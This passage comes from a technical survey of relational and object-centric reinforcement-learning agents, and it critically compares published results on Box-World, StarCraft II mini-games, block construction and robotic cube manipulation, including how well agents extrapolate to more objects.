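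Both agents had seen the test's withheld key-lock combinations in training, but only on distractor branches, where opening the box lost a point and ended the level. A rule such as "never use this combination" therefore fitted all the training data, and an agent that learned it would fail the test even if it could match keys to locks perfectly. The control agent's 13% may be partly due to such a rule. The relational agent evidently did not learn it. This is a real advantage, because its structure favoured matching keys to locks, which fitted the training data equally well and also worked in the test.

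### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player commands many units and sees only part of the map. Zambaldi and colleagues used seven mini-games that isolate parts of the game, such as collecting minerals or defeating a group of enemies. They added a recurrent layer to both agents to give them a memory of recent events, and trained them for 10 billion steps. The table shows the agents' mean scores and those of a grandmaster, a highly ranked human player.

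| Mini-game | Best earlier agent | Control agent | Relational agent | Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 26 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 104 | 187 | 196 | 177 |
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 50 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 132 | 295 | 303 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 125 | 602 | 736 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 3,351 | 5,055 | 4,906 | 7,566 |
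| Build Marines | 6 | 120 | 123 | 133 |

The relational agent set new records on six of the games and beat the grandmaster on four. But the control agent scored within 5% of it on every game except Defeat Zerglings And Banelings, where the relational agent scored 22% higher. The control was ahead on Collect Minerals And Gas, although the paper's text describes the relational agent as equal or better on all seven games. Most of the improvement over earlier agents must therefore have come from what the two agents shared. Zambaldi and colleagues list a better learning algorithm, more tuning, longer training and a different way of selecting actions.

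Zambaldi and colleagues also tested whether agents generalise to different numbers of units. In Collect Mineral Shards, the agent controls two soldiers, called marines, who gather minerals scattered over the map. After training, the agents were tested with between one and ten marines. An agent that treats marines as independent units should be able to use extra ones to collect more minerals. The best single training run of the relational agent generalised better than the control, at least with medium-sized networks. But results varied widely between runs, and the advantage shrank with larger networks. Zambaldi and colleagues suggested that larger networks may overfit the training levels, and they concluded that the question needed more work.

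The agent's design may have contributed to this weak result. The agent compresses the screen into an 8-by-8 grid before applying attention, so attention always relates 64 entities, whether the map holds two marines or ten. Two marines standing close together can fall into the same cell. Because the network doesn't have a separate vector for each marine, nothing in its structure makes it treat a third marine like the first two.

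### Later tests of Box-World

Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), who worked at DeepMind like Zambaldi and colleagues, used the puzzle again in *Relational recurrent neural networks*. Their agent saw only a window of 5 by 5 pixels around itself, so it had to remember which boxes it had passed. The network stores several memory vectors and relates them through self-attention. After a billion steps, it solved 98% of levels with up to five boxes, compared with 73% for a ConvLSTM, a recurrent network whose memory has the layout of an image. The gap is almost the same as in the original experiment, but again the weaker network had not mastered the training levels.

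A year later, a stronger network without attention matched the attention-based agent on the fully visible Box-World puzzle. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) describe the network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They stacked three ConvLSTM layers and ran the stack three times before every move. They also gave each cell a pooled summary of the whole grid, so information could cross the room without passing through every cell in between. Their levels had up to four boxes on the correct path and distractor branches of three boxes, as in the harder of the two original training settings.

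After 200 million steps, the ConvLSTM network solved about 80% of the levels, the best residual network about 50%, and the relational agent under 10%. The residual network was bigger than the original control, with eight blocks of 64 channels instead of three to six blocks of 26. With more training, several methods came close to 100%, including the ConvLSTM network, and Guez and colleagues confirm that the relational agent can learn the task well. Self-attention is therefore unnecessary for mastering the training levels, and the relational agent was the slowest of the three to learn. The original 2018 control failed at least partly because it was a weak residual network.

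Guez and colleagues tested their network on longer sequences in Sokoban rather than Box-World. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. They trained the network on levels with four boxes and tested it with up to seven on a grid of the same size. With seven boxes, the success rate of their large network fell by 3.5 percentage points, while that of a smaller version fell by 18.5. So a network without explicit object representations can handle more objects than it trained on, and here the larger model extrapolated better, the opposite of the trend in the marine test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) investigates whether this type of agent plans internally in Sokoban, where it outperforms MuZero, an agent that searches ahead with a learned model of the game.

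Clift, Doryn and colleagues (2019), in *Logic and the 2-Simplicial Transformer*, rebuilt the relational agent and reproduced its results, though with more training. Their version reached over 93% on levels with up to five boxes after 2.35 billion steps. They also report that the original experiments ended every episode after 120 steps, a limit that the 2018 paper does not mention. They argue that such a limit works as a hidden curriculum, because early in training it gives the agent more practice with the first moves of a level. They trained without it, which may explain part of the extra training needed.

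Clift and colleagues then made the puzzle harder by requiring two keys for the gem, each at the end of its own chain of boxes. In half of the levels, opening an extra box called a bridge uses up a key from one chain to supply a key from the other, which makes the gem unreachable. Relational agents levelled off at solving about 85% of levels, and doubling the number of attention blocks did not help. Agents cannot fail levels that have no bridge, so they solved only about 70% of the levels that have one. A modified transformer, which also computes attention over groups of three entities, did clearly better. Ordinary attention compares entities in pairs, so a relational agent that uses it may still be poorly suited to a task whose rule involves three things at once.

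The amount of training required has shaped much of the later work. Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Grid-to-Graph*, cut the puzzle to two boxes on the correct path and one distractor so that agents could train within 10 million steps. Kucuksubasi and Surer (2020), in *Relational-Grid-World*, also used levels with one or two boxes. They found that self-attention and PrediNet, a network designed to output explicit relations between pairs of objects, performed about equally well. Levels this short are a weak test of whether agents can solve longer puzzles than those they trained on.

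In *A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models*, Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues (2020) turned Box-World into an image classification task to avoid the computation that reinforcement learning requires. Each network had to decide whether a picture showed an unbroken chain of keys and locks leading to the gem. The researchers gave all networks about the same number of weights and tuned each one. They trained the networks on chains of one or two links and tested them on chains of three and five. Most generalised poorly, including PrediNet and another relational network.

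Differences between the two experiments may explain why this result seems to contradict the relational agent's success with ten boxes. A classifier must judge the whole chain in a single pass, whereas an agent opens one box, receives a new image with that box gone and chooses again, so the updated image helps it follow the chain. Klinger and colleagues also trained on shorter chains, which gave their networks less evidence that the rule continues beyond two links.

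*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (Brothers, 2025) used a small Box-World to compare transformers that receive objects with transformers that receive pixels. The levels had two boxes on the correct path and two distractors, on a 7 by 7 grid. One set of transformers received only the objects, such as keys and locks, as at most 8 vectors. The other received every pixel and the key in hand, 50 vectors in all, most of them irrelevant. Maximum pooling, the method in the original agent, learned best from objects and worst from pixels. Brothers attributes the first result to the gem's colour. The gem is white, which has the highest possible value in every colour channel, so the maximum always selects it. The light grey floor is close to white, which probably made the method fail when floor pixels were included. Pooling with attention, which weights each vector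 by its relevance to a chosen one, lost the least performance when the irrelevant vectors were added. Brothers compared only transformers and did not test longer levels, so these results concern how easily an agent learns, not how well it generalises.

Published tests of language-model agents seem to use simpler versions of the Box-World puzzle. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a model moves through a text grid where it may have to fetch a key before it can open a door. The prompt explains this and the other rules. In Box-World, an agent has to discover such rules from rewards, then use them to choose between several keys and locks.

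The original gap in Box-World has disappeared on the training levels. The gap on longer sequences and new combinations has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because the teams that retrained agents on sequences of four or five boxes did not report tests on longer ones. A simple experiment would be to train the network of Guez and colleagues until it solves nearly every level with up to four boxes, then test it on levels with six, eight and ten.

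## Construction and robot manipulation with object positions given

Agents in Box-World had to treat cells of an image as if they were objects. A simulator can avoid this approximation by giving the agent a list of every object's position, size and type. In several experiments, agents have used such lists to build with blocks, stack cubes and push cubes around a table. These experiments test how well an agent uses a description made of objects, but not whether it could extract one from a camera image.

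### Building with blocks

*Structured agents for physical construction* (Bapst, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) introduced four building tasks in a simulated two-dimensional world. At each step, the agent takes a rectangular block from a supply and places it in the scene, and the simulation runs under gravity until everything comes to rest. The agent can make a block sticky, so that it bonds with whatever it touches. An episode ends if a block touches an obstacle.

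| Task | What the agent must build | Reward | Cost of a sticky block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | Copies of up to eight target blocks, in the same places | 1 per target covered | 0.5 |
| Connecting | A structure that links the floor to three high targets | 1 per target reached | None |
| Covering | Shelters over obstacles, without touching them | Length of obstacle covered | 2 |
| Covering Hard | The same, from a limited supply of blocks | Length of obstacle covered | 0.5 |

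The researchers built seven agents. Two compress the scene into a single vector, one with an image network and the other with a recurrent network that reads the objects one after another. (An MLP that read them all at once did no better than the recurrent network.) A third agent uses a graph network and outputs continuous actions. The other four use a graph network to choose among discrete actions, and differ in whether they receive a list of objects or a separate picture of each object, and in whether they plan. The researchers trained each agent ten times from different random starting weights, on scenes that became harder as training went on, and report the median of the ten runs.

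The largest effect came from how the agent specifies where a block should go. An agent with absolute actions chooses coordinates in the scene, while one with relative actions chooses an object in the scene and a horizontal offset from it, and the simulator computes the height that places the new block on top. Almost every agent did at least as well with relative actions. The best relative agents earned up to 1.7 times the reward of the best absolute ones, and up to 2.4 times on the hardest levels. With relative actions, putting one block on another is the same action everywhere in the scene, whereas an absolute agent has to learn it again for each location.

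In Connecting and Covering, the relative agent did better than the absolute agent even though it had more actions to choose from, about 20,000 against 7,000, so having fewer actions can't fully explain its advantage. It did have fewer in Silhouette, where the discrete agents had about 20,000 relative actions or 900,000 absolute ones. Setting the height automatically does help, since it gives the agent some knowledge about stacking. When Bapst and colleagues made the agent choose the height too, learning became harder, although the runs that began to learn reached about the same final reward.

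The factors of 1.7 and 2.4 don't measure the effect of action format alone, because the best agent with relative actions in every task was also the discrete graph network. With absolute actions, the graph network had no consistent advantage, and the best agent in Connecting was the recurrent network.

The two types of graph agent also performed very differently. The discrete agent computes Q-values on the edges of its graph. The edge from block D in the supply to block B in the scene stands for "place D on B", with a separate value for each of 15 offsets. The continuous agent pools the whole graph into one vector and computes the action from that. Bapst and colleagues suggest that computing values on the edges suits the problem better. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two agents also differ in learning algorithm, curriculum and number of message-passing rounds. In Covering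 Hard the order reversed, with the continuous agent ahead on the median and the discrete agent ahead only on its best seed.

A cleaner comparison changed only the number of rounds in the discrete agent. The table gives its median reward.

| Task | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 3.75 | 4.04 | 4.06 |
| Connecting | 2.49 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
| Covering | 3.41 | 3.96 | 4.01 |
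| Covering Hard | 2.62 | 3.03 | 3.02 |

Going from one round of message passing to three raised the reward by 8% to 16%, and two more rounds added almost nothing. The graph is fully connected, so each block receives information from every other block in a single round. The extra rounds must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by letting the network work out how one pair of blocks affects another pair. Removing the edges that matched no contact or possible action, about three quarters of the total, made the agent do worse, although with seven rounds its best run caught up with the fully connected version.

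Planning helped most in Connecting and Covering Hard, the two tasks that need foresight. The planning agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out promising sequences of moves in simulation before making one. On the hardest scenes, it raised the median reward from 2.17 to 2.72 out of a possible 3 in Connecting, and from 3.60 to 4.61 in Covering Hard. The search used the true simulator, so these gains are an upper limit on what an agent could get from a learned model. With a learned graph-network model, the agent improved faster at first but ended no better than the agent without planning. Search without the trained network to guide it did poorly even when given a lot of computation.

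The agents trained on Silhouette scenes with one to eight targets and were tested on scenes with nine and sixteen. The discrete graph agents covered nearly twice as many targets as they had seen in any training scene, while the other agents' rewards levelled off or collapsed. In Connecting, all targets in a training scene were at the same height. When the test scenes mixed heights, the discrete graph agents' rewards fell only a little, while the other agents' rewards fell to almost nothing. Adding a fourth layer of obstacles reduced the graph agents' rewards more, but they still did much better than the others.

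The agents without a graph were already at a disadvantage in training. On the hardest training scenes, even the best absolute agents sometimes left out blocks at the base of a structure or built piles at the sides that didn't reach anything. In some tests with many more objects, the recurrent network did best when the researchers removed some objects from its input, so it could not deliberately cover any targets that were removed. The action format also suits Silhouette especially well. An agent that picks a target as its reference object automatically places the block at that target's height, so it only has to choose a block of the right size, the offset and the order, and it can repeat the same choice for each of sixteen targets. The result is impressive for the combination of graph, relative actions and output on edges, but it doesn't measure the graph's effect separately.

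In *Learning to Build*, Wang, Kirschner and colleagues (2026) argue that the Connecting task tends to produce similar umbrella-shaped structures, and that agents allowed to use glue without penalty learn habits that fail with loose blocks. Their agent builds columns, arches and bridges without glue, and it uses an image network instead of a graph. The network receives pictures of the structure, the targets and the obstacles and predicts where future blocks will go. The agent's actions are still relative to objects, since each candidate lines up an edge of the new block with an edge of a placed one, at one of five offsets. A stability calculation discards any placement that would cause a collapse. Over 15 tasks, the trained policy visited 5,763 partial structures, compared with 24,866 for A*, a standard search algorithm. An agent can therefore build with object-relative actions and no graph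 network, although Wang and colleagues did not compare this design with a graph-based one.

In *Learning to build covering structures with continuous adjustments*, Vallat, Kamgarpour and Parascho (2026) used a graph in training an agent to build an arch with two robots, one placing the next block while the other holds up the free end. The graph's edges hold the blocks' relative positions, so moving or turning the whole structure leaves the input unchanged. Each available type of block has its own node, which the network uses to compute how likely the agent is to choose that type and exactly where to put the block. Bapst and colleagues had named such continuous actions, attached to a node or edge, as a goal for later research. The new agent clearly outperformed an earlier algorithm for mixed discrete and continuous actions, and the two robots built a real arch from 3D-printed blocks. The comparison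 was between learning algorithms, so it doesn't measure how much the graph contributed.

### Stacking cubes with a robot arm

In the construction tasks, a single action puts a block in its place, whereas a robot has to reach for the block, grip it, lift it and let go without knocking anything over. Li, Jabri and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to stack five-centimetre cubes. Each action moves the gripper slightly and sets the distance between its fingers. The input gives each cube's position, orientation and speed, its position relative to the gripper, and its goal. The agent earns a reward only for cubes within five centimetres of their goals, apart from a small adjustment to make it move the gripper away from a finished tower.

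Li and colleagues compared a fully connected graph network, with attention and three rounds of message passing, with an MLP under three training schedules. The direct schedule started with six cubes. The uniform schedule drew a random number from one to six for each episode. The sequential schedule started with one cube and added another whenever the agent had mastered the current number. Only the graph network with the sequential schedule learned to stack six cubes.

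The graph network needs the schedule because an untrained agent almost never stacks six cubes by accident and so rarely receives the full reward. The schedule presumably helps the graph network more than the MLP because the graph network applies the functions it has already learned to each new cube. Performance still dipped at many of the transitions, most severely from one cube to two, when the network first had to handle more than one object.

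The table shows success rates for a single tower, with the number of training steps in brackets. The last column gives results for an earlier method that learned partly from human demonstrations.

| Height of tower | Three rounds | One round | Earlier method with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cubes | 93% (23 million) | 90% (23 million) | 91% (850 million) |
| 5 cubes | 84% (27 million) | 77% (26 million) | 50% (1,000 million) |
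| 6 cubes | 75% (30 million) | 40% (55 million) | 32% (2,300 million) |

The earlier method used a different learning algorithm, so the architecture accounts for only part of the gap. Li and colleagues tried to combine the demonstrations with their own algorithm but could not get it to work.

They trained the main agent with three seeds and the alternatives with one each. One run per setting is too few to estimate how often an MLP would fail, but the MLP failed under all the schedules, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. No flat baseline mastered building a tower, so the experiment compares only how the two networks learn.

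The zero-shot tests covered only the graph network. An agent trained on towers of a given height could usually build one cube higher, but its success fell sharply beyond that. It coped better with two or more extra cubes when the goal was two or three separate towers instead of one. Both goals involve the same number of cubes and about the same number of moves, so the main obstacle was probably the instability of a tall tower. The recorded failures support this. In some, the tower fell and the agent ran out of time to rebuild it. In others, the gripper got stuck hovering next to a cube that lay too close to the base.

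To build a pyramid, the agent must rest a cube on two others, which it had never done in training. It built pyramids of several sizes, including some with more cubes than it had trained on. The agent trained on towers of four did better on pyramids of five and six cubes than the agent trained on towers of six. Li and colleagues suggest that longer practice with tall towers made the agent specialise in stacking straight up.

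### From three objects to six

Zhou and colleagues' robot-arm experiment comes closest to a direct comparison of flat and entity-based networks, because an MLP, a Deep Sets network and an entity transformer all receive the same numerical inputs. The newer *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a robot policy with a continually updated graph of the scene learned faster and more robustly than one with only a camera. However, the graph supplied extra information as well as structure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure.

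Zhou and colleagues used three subtasks: pushing a cube to a place on the table, flipping a switch, and stacking one cube on another. They trained each network with five seeds. With a single cube or switch, all three networks learned quickly. With three cubes, the MLP learned almost nothing by trial and error, and it did no better when trained to imitate 5,000 recorded successes. The transformer reached nearly 100% success with the same recordings. The MLP's difficulty therefore cannot come only from failing to find a solution by trial and error.

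For count extrapolation, the researchers trained each network with three entities and tested it with one to six. The switch test is the informative one because the MLP learned the training task there. The MLP did fairly well with one or two switches but failed completely with four or more, while both entity-based networks still succeeded. With six switches, the entity-based networks also beat a hand-written controller that handles one switch at a time using a separately trained policy. The MLP was unlikely to handle the extra switches because training never adjusts the weights for its padded input slots. An MLP trained on varying numbers of switches would have been a stronger baseline.

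Deep Sets usually extrapolated better than the transformer, which did badly with a single cube or switch. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the transformer had learned to rely on interactions between entities. In training, the softmax always divided attention among three entities. A lone entity receives all the attention, and the later layers had never processed the output this produces. The test stopped at six cubes. Mattes and colleagues retested entity transformers in a 2026 study of count extrapolation.

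In the main pushing test, Zhou and colleagues switched off collisions between cubes to make training easier for every network. The cubes passed through one another, and only the gripper could knock one out of place. This removes much of the reason to relate one cube to another, and it favours Deep Sets, which processes each cube separately. An appendix repeats the test with collisions on. Every network's performance fell by about 15%, and the transformer now often beat Deep Sets. The general result still holds, but the ranking of the two entity-based networks depends on how much the objects interfere with each other.

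The researchers also ran two recombination tests. In the harder one, an agent trained on pushing two cubes and on stacking one cube on another had to push one cube into position before stacking the other on top of it. The transformer succeeded in 60% of attempts and the MLP in 5%. The MLP had only partly learned the training tasks, succeeding just over 35% of the time on each. If its chances on the two halves were independent, it would finish both about 12% of the time, so it did somewhat worse than its weak training results would predict. The transformer's 60% is more striking, because nothing in training showed the agent that one subtask had to come before the other.

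In the other test, agents trained on two cubes and on two switches had to handle all four objects in one episode. Here the entity-based networks did worse than the hand-written controller, probably because they had not learned both skills properly. Deep Sets solved the two-switch task every time when trained on it alone, but only 48% of the time when also trained on cubes. *GraphPoint* (Luo and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark for robots that learn from demonstrations. It tests new pairings of familiar objects and actions within a subtask separately from new sequences of familiar subtasks. It also uses matched starting scenes that differ in one respect, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by recognising the scene and ignoring the instruction.

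### Objects that the agent can ignore

In a pushing test, adding cubes also makes the task longer. Mambelli, Träuble and colleagues (2022) changed only the number of cubes in *Compositional Multi-Object Reinforcement Learning with Linear Relation Networks*. Their simulated three-fingered robot must move one particular cube to a target on the floor or in the air, while the other cubes are distractors. They trained all agents with three cubes, using five seeds, then tested them with zero to nine distractors.

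They compared three ways of combining the objects. One was a self-attention module modelled on the one in Zambaldi and colleagues' agent, with extensively tuned settings. Another, a relation network, computes a vector for every pair of objects and adds them up. Their own proposal, the linear relation network, pairs each object $o_i$ only with the goal $o_g$:

$$z=\text{LayerNorm}\Big(f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(o_i,o_g)\Big)\Big)$$

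Here $g$ is a small MLP, $f$ is a linear function, and LayerNorm rescales the result to a fixed mean and variance. With nine cubes and three fingers, the network computes 12 pairs instead of the full relation network's 169.

Both relation networks learned the tasks almost perfectly and kept their success rate at every number of distractors. The attention agent learned more slowly, with more variation between seeds, and failed entirely once the scene had more than two extra cubes. It also got worse with fewer cubes than in training, although a lone cube should be easier to push. The transformer of Zhou and colleagues also did worse with one entity but kept working with six. The experiments differ in robot, learning algorithm and task, so comparing them doesn't show why only one of the attention networks extrapolated to more objects.

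The formula does not relate the cubes to one another. It describes a Deep Sets network with an added rescaling step, in which each entity's vector also includes the goal. Mambelli and colleagues found that the agent could not learn even the training task if $g$ received each object without the goal. This is unsurprising, because the goal identifies which cube to move. The task requires comparing every object with the goal, which a network can do without a full graph.

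The rescaling helped the agent extrapolate because it keeps the scale of the result constant however many cubes there are. When the researchers replaced it with an average, the agent still learned the task with three cubes but succeeded less often as they added more. Increasing the size of $z$ from 25 numbers to 100 made the agent slightly better in training but about 20% worse with nine distractors. Zhou and colleagues' enlarged Deep Sets policy also did better in training and extrapolated worse.

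Mambelli and colleagues varied the number of distractors in training from zero to three. The attention agent always did best at the number it had trained on. The full relation network needed two distractors in training before it could handle any number, while the linear version needed only one. Even a network with the right structure needs training on the relevant situations, such as one cube blocking the way to another, before it can deal with crowded scenes.

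### Imitation and reinforcement learning with the same network

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Interpretable Robot Manipulation with Graph Neural Networks*, kept the network fixed and changed how it learned. Their task is simpler than that of Li and colleagues because a ready-made routine grips and carries the blocks, and the graph network only decides which block to move and where to put it. The network receives a fully connected graph with a node for every block and goal. Each node holds the item's type, its position, and whether the goal is already filled.

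The network trained by imitation learned from 20 demonstrations, a total of 90 moves, in which a hand-written program packed and unpacked boxes of three or four blocks. It stacked nine blocks with a success rate between 85% and 100%, depending on the type of graph network, and averaged 75% in tests with up to 40 blocks. With reinforcement learning, the graph network reached 57% on stacks of three. A sequential schedule like that of Li and colleagues raised this to 67%, and an MLP reached 45%. None of the reinforcement-learning agents found a good policy beyond six blocks. Adding a training signal from the same demonstrations helped little outside the range those demonstrations covered.

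The comparison is uneven, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that the learning method matters more than the graph. The reinforcement-learning agents trained on every stack size from two to nine, so their poor results with nine blocks show that they did not learn the task and are little evidence about extrapolation. They also had little time to learn. Lin and colleagues allowed 2,000 moves per stack size, which is only about 220 attempts at a nine-block stack, while the agent of Li and colleagues practised for 30 million steps in episodes of at most 300, or at least 100,000 attempts. The experiment does establish that using a graph network is not enough for generalisation. The network also has to learn the right rule, which it can do with little training from good demonstrations.

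An analysis of the trained networks supports this. Lin and colleagues searched for the inputs that most influenced each decision. A network trained by reinforcement learning relied almost entirely on height, whereas one trained to imitate a program also used the mark that shows whether a goal is filled. The program puts the highest block in the lowest free goal. A network can follow this rule by scoring each node with a linear function of its height and choosing the node with the best score. Xu and colleagues expect this combination of a linear function and a maximum to extrapolate. The rule's simplicity may explain why the policy still worked with 40 blocks, but it gives little reason to expect the same in tasks where blocks interfere with one another.

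The type of graph network made a large difference once the goals changed. The table gives the success rates of four types trained on the same demonstrations.

| Type of graph network | Pyramid of six blocks | Three stacks of three | Moving blocks between closed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph convolution | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| GraphSage, which averages the neighbours | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
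| Attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Gated recurrent network | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

All four accept any number of blocks, but the gated network learned a rule based on exact coordinates, which worked for a single structure and failed for several standing side by side. The attention network also ran on a real arm without further training and completed all 20 attempts at each of four tasks, despite errors of up to two centimetres in the estimated positions.

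### Separating the network from the coordinates

Several of these experiments use relative positions, such as offsets from a reference block or a cube's position relative to the gripper. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested how much relative positions contribute by training an MLP and an entity transformer on 13 Atari video games. They trained each network with absolute coordinates and with coordinates relative to an anchor object, usually the player's character. Every combination of network and coordinates had five seeds and 10 million training steps. A program extracted the objects from the game's memory without error.

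In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. The other columns show how much of its score each agent lost, without further training, when the researchers shifted the whole scene, reshuffled the list of objects or altered the games.

| Agent | Score | Shifted scene | Reshuffled list | Altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| MLP, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
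| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | About 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative | 1.10 | 1% | About 0 | 4% |

With absolute coordinates, the transformer scored no better than the MLP, and both scored below an ordinary image network at 0.69. Relative coordinates helped both, the transformer far more, although a few games such as Asterix account for most of that difference. Unlike the MLP, the transformer withstands reshuffling because it ignores order. Withstanding a shift requires relative coordinates, which cancel it by subtracting the anchor's position. Changing both the network and the coordinates at once would make gains from the coordinates look like gains from the transformer.

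Derstroff and colleagues also built a game of tag in which the agent chases one target among moving distractors. After training with five distractors, the relative transformer caught the target about 22 times per episode whether the scene had none, one, five or ten. The same network with absolute coordinates made 1.8 catches. Coordinates relative to the target worked almost as well as those relative to the player, with 20.7 catches, but coordinates relative to a fixed landmark gave 1.4 and those relative to a random distractor 0.7. The designer must therefore know which object matters and build that knowledge into the relative agents' input.

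In simulated table football, the relative transformer, with the ball as anchor, scored 49,927 of 50,000 goals against the same network with absolute coordinates. It conceded only 330 goals to an MLP that also used absolute coordinates.

A graph whose edges hold the displacement between each pair of objects would give the same protection against shifts without needing an anchor, but the number of edges would grow with the square of the number of objects. Vallat and colleagues use such edges for their arches. Derstroff and colleagues leave comparing the two designs to future work.

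## Tests with many more objects than in training

Zhou and colleagues tested with at most six cubes, and Li and colleagues' agent could usually build towers only one cube higher than those it had trained on. Mattes and colleagues surveyed how many objects other robot policies had handled, then trained their own policy with at most nine cubes and tested it with up to thirty. They measured whole-task success, the share of episodes in which every object reaches its goal.

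### Published results by number of objects

Most policies in the survey learn the robot's movements themselves. Among these, the highest whole-task success rate with six objects is 75%, for Li and colleagues' six-cube tower. With eight objects it is 36%, for an agent that learned from recordings. Both agents trained with as many objects as they faced in the test, so neither number measures extrapolation. Agents that trained with fewer objects and were tested with six scored lower. For example, *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* trained its agent with three objects. The agent rearranged three objects in 83% of attempts but six in only 26%, even with exact positions as input.

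Higher numbers appear in the survey only where the task or the score is less demanding.

| Test | Score | Difference from whole-task success with learned movements |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking six cubes | 96% | Only one target cube has to be in place |
| Building with 16 magnetic blocks | 91% | Virtual grippers move the blocks without grasping them |
| Packing 18 boxes | 98% | A script does the picking and placing, and the score is the share of box volume inside a zone |
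| Rearranging 30 blocks | 54% | The world is symbolic, with no simulated physics |

The 30-block result comes from a graph network that Janisch and colleagues trained in 2020 on scenes with five blocks, a sixth as many. Lin and colleagues' graph network also handled up to 40 blocks when a ready-made routine did the gripping and carrying. Graph networks can evidently decide which block to move in scenes far larger than those they were trained on. The difficulty starts when the agent must also learn to move a block without disturbing the others.

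Since even the definitions of success differ, the survey can't rank architectures.

### Learning from recordings of up to eight cubes

The 36% comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, includes tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles one to four cubes. Each number of cubes has its own recordings and its own policy. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) added a version with eight cubes. In the recordings, a scripted robot keeps moving random cubes to random places. The agent must then reach five goals that the script never aimed for, three that rearrange the cubes and two that stack them.

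Three later sources report results on the cube tasks: *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026), *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026). The table shows the best average success rate in each source. The first row uses the figures Mattes and colleagues list for the original benchmark.

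| Source | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 4 cubes | 8 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OGBench* | 40% | 4% | 0% | |
| *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* | 67% | 15% | About 0% | |
| *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* | 69% | 45% | 28% | |
| Jeon and Lee | | | 74% | 15% |
| Park and colleagues | | | | 36% |

The results in the last two rows come from far more data than the usual few million recorded steps. Jeon and Lee used 100 million steps for four cubes and a billion for eight, and the 36% result required 100 million.

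Park and colleagues trained four standard methods, all with MLPs, on up to a billion steps. All four scored 0% with eight cubes, though they generally did well with two. Making one method's network up to 35 times larger did not solve the task. The methods that succeeded at all split the task over time, with one network proposing a situation to reach about 50 steps later and another choosing the movements that lead there. The best of these, SHARSA, reached 36% with 100 million steps but only 21% with a billion. The 36% averages scores of 97%, 58% and 24% on the rearrangement goals and almost nothing on the stacking goals.

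These agents were trained and tested on exactly eight cubes, so their failures reflect difficulty learning rather than extrapolating to more cubes. The results also don't settle whether object structure would help. Park and colleagues tried transformers, but a dense layer first mixed all the input numbers together, and the network then split the result into pieces, none of which corresponded to a cube. The obvious comparison would be an entity transformer trained on the same recordings.

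It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the cubes themselves. Park and colleagues attribute it to the length of the task. Two of the four standard methods estimate the value of one step from their own estimate for the next, so their errors add up over a long task. Park and colleagues showed this in a puzzle without objects, where the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of hundreds or thousands of consecutive states. Jeon and Lee reduced the build-up of errors by learning the values of short stretches before those of long ones. Their method reached 93% in a maze for a simulated humanoid but only 37% with four cubes and 5% with eight, although the maze takes more steps. They conclude that length alone doesn't explain why the cube tasks are hard.

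### Extending a one-cube skill

Mattes and colleagues' method, WAVE, starts from a network that can already move a single cube, instead of learning to handle many cubes from scratch.

1. **Skill.** Reinforcement learning trains a network to carry one cube from any resting position to any goal. It succeeds in 97% of attempts, and its weights then stay frozen.
2. **Selection.** A second network scores every cube that is not yet at its goal, using the same weights for each, and the robot works on the cube with the highest score.
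3. **Presentation.** The skill receives the state of the robot, the selected cube and that cube's goal, as if the table were otherwise empty.
4. **Local view.** A shared function compares each of the other cubes with the selected one and returns a fixed number of scores. For each score, the network keeps only the lowest value over all the other cubes.
5. **Correction.** From this summary, a further network adjusts the numbers that go into the skill and the commands that come out of it.

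The selection score combines travel distance with two learned quantities:

$$v_i=\beta\tanh f_i-\alpha\Big(d_i+\frac{\ell_i}{\hat p_i}\Big)+\theta_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from the gripper to cube $i$, and $\ell_i$ is roughly the distance from the cube to its goal. The network estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that an attempt will succeed, so $1/\hat p_i$ is the expected number of attempts. A blocked cube has a low $\hat p_i$ and drops down the ranking. The learned priority $f_i$ can change the order of cubes with similar travel distances, and $\theta_i$ is a bonus for staying with the current cube. The network has no built-in rule that a tower needs its bottom cube first, so it must learn this from the reward.

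Steps 4 and 5 amount to two short formulas. With $x_i$ for the selected cube and $\phi_k$ for the function that gives score $k$,

$$c_k=\min_{j\neq i}\phi_k(x_j,x_i)\qquad \tilde z=m\,z+o$$

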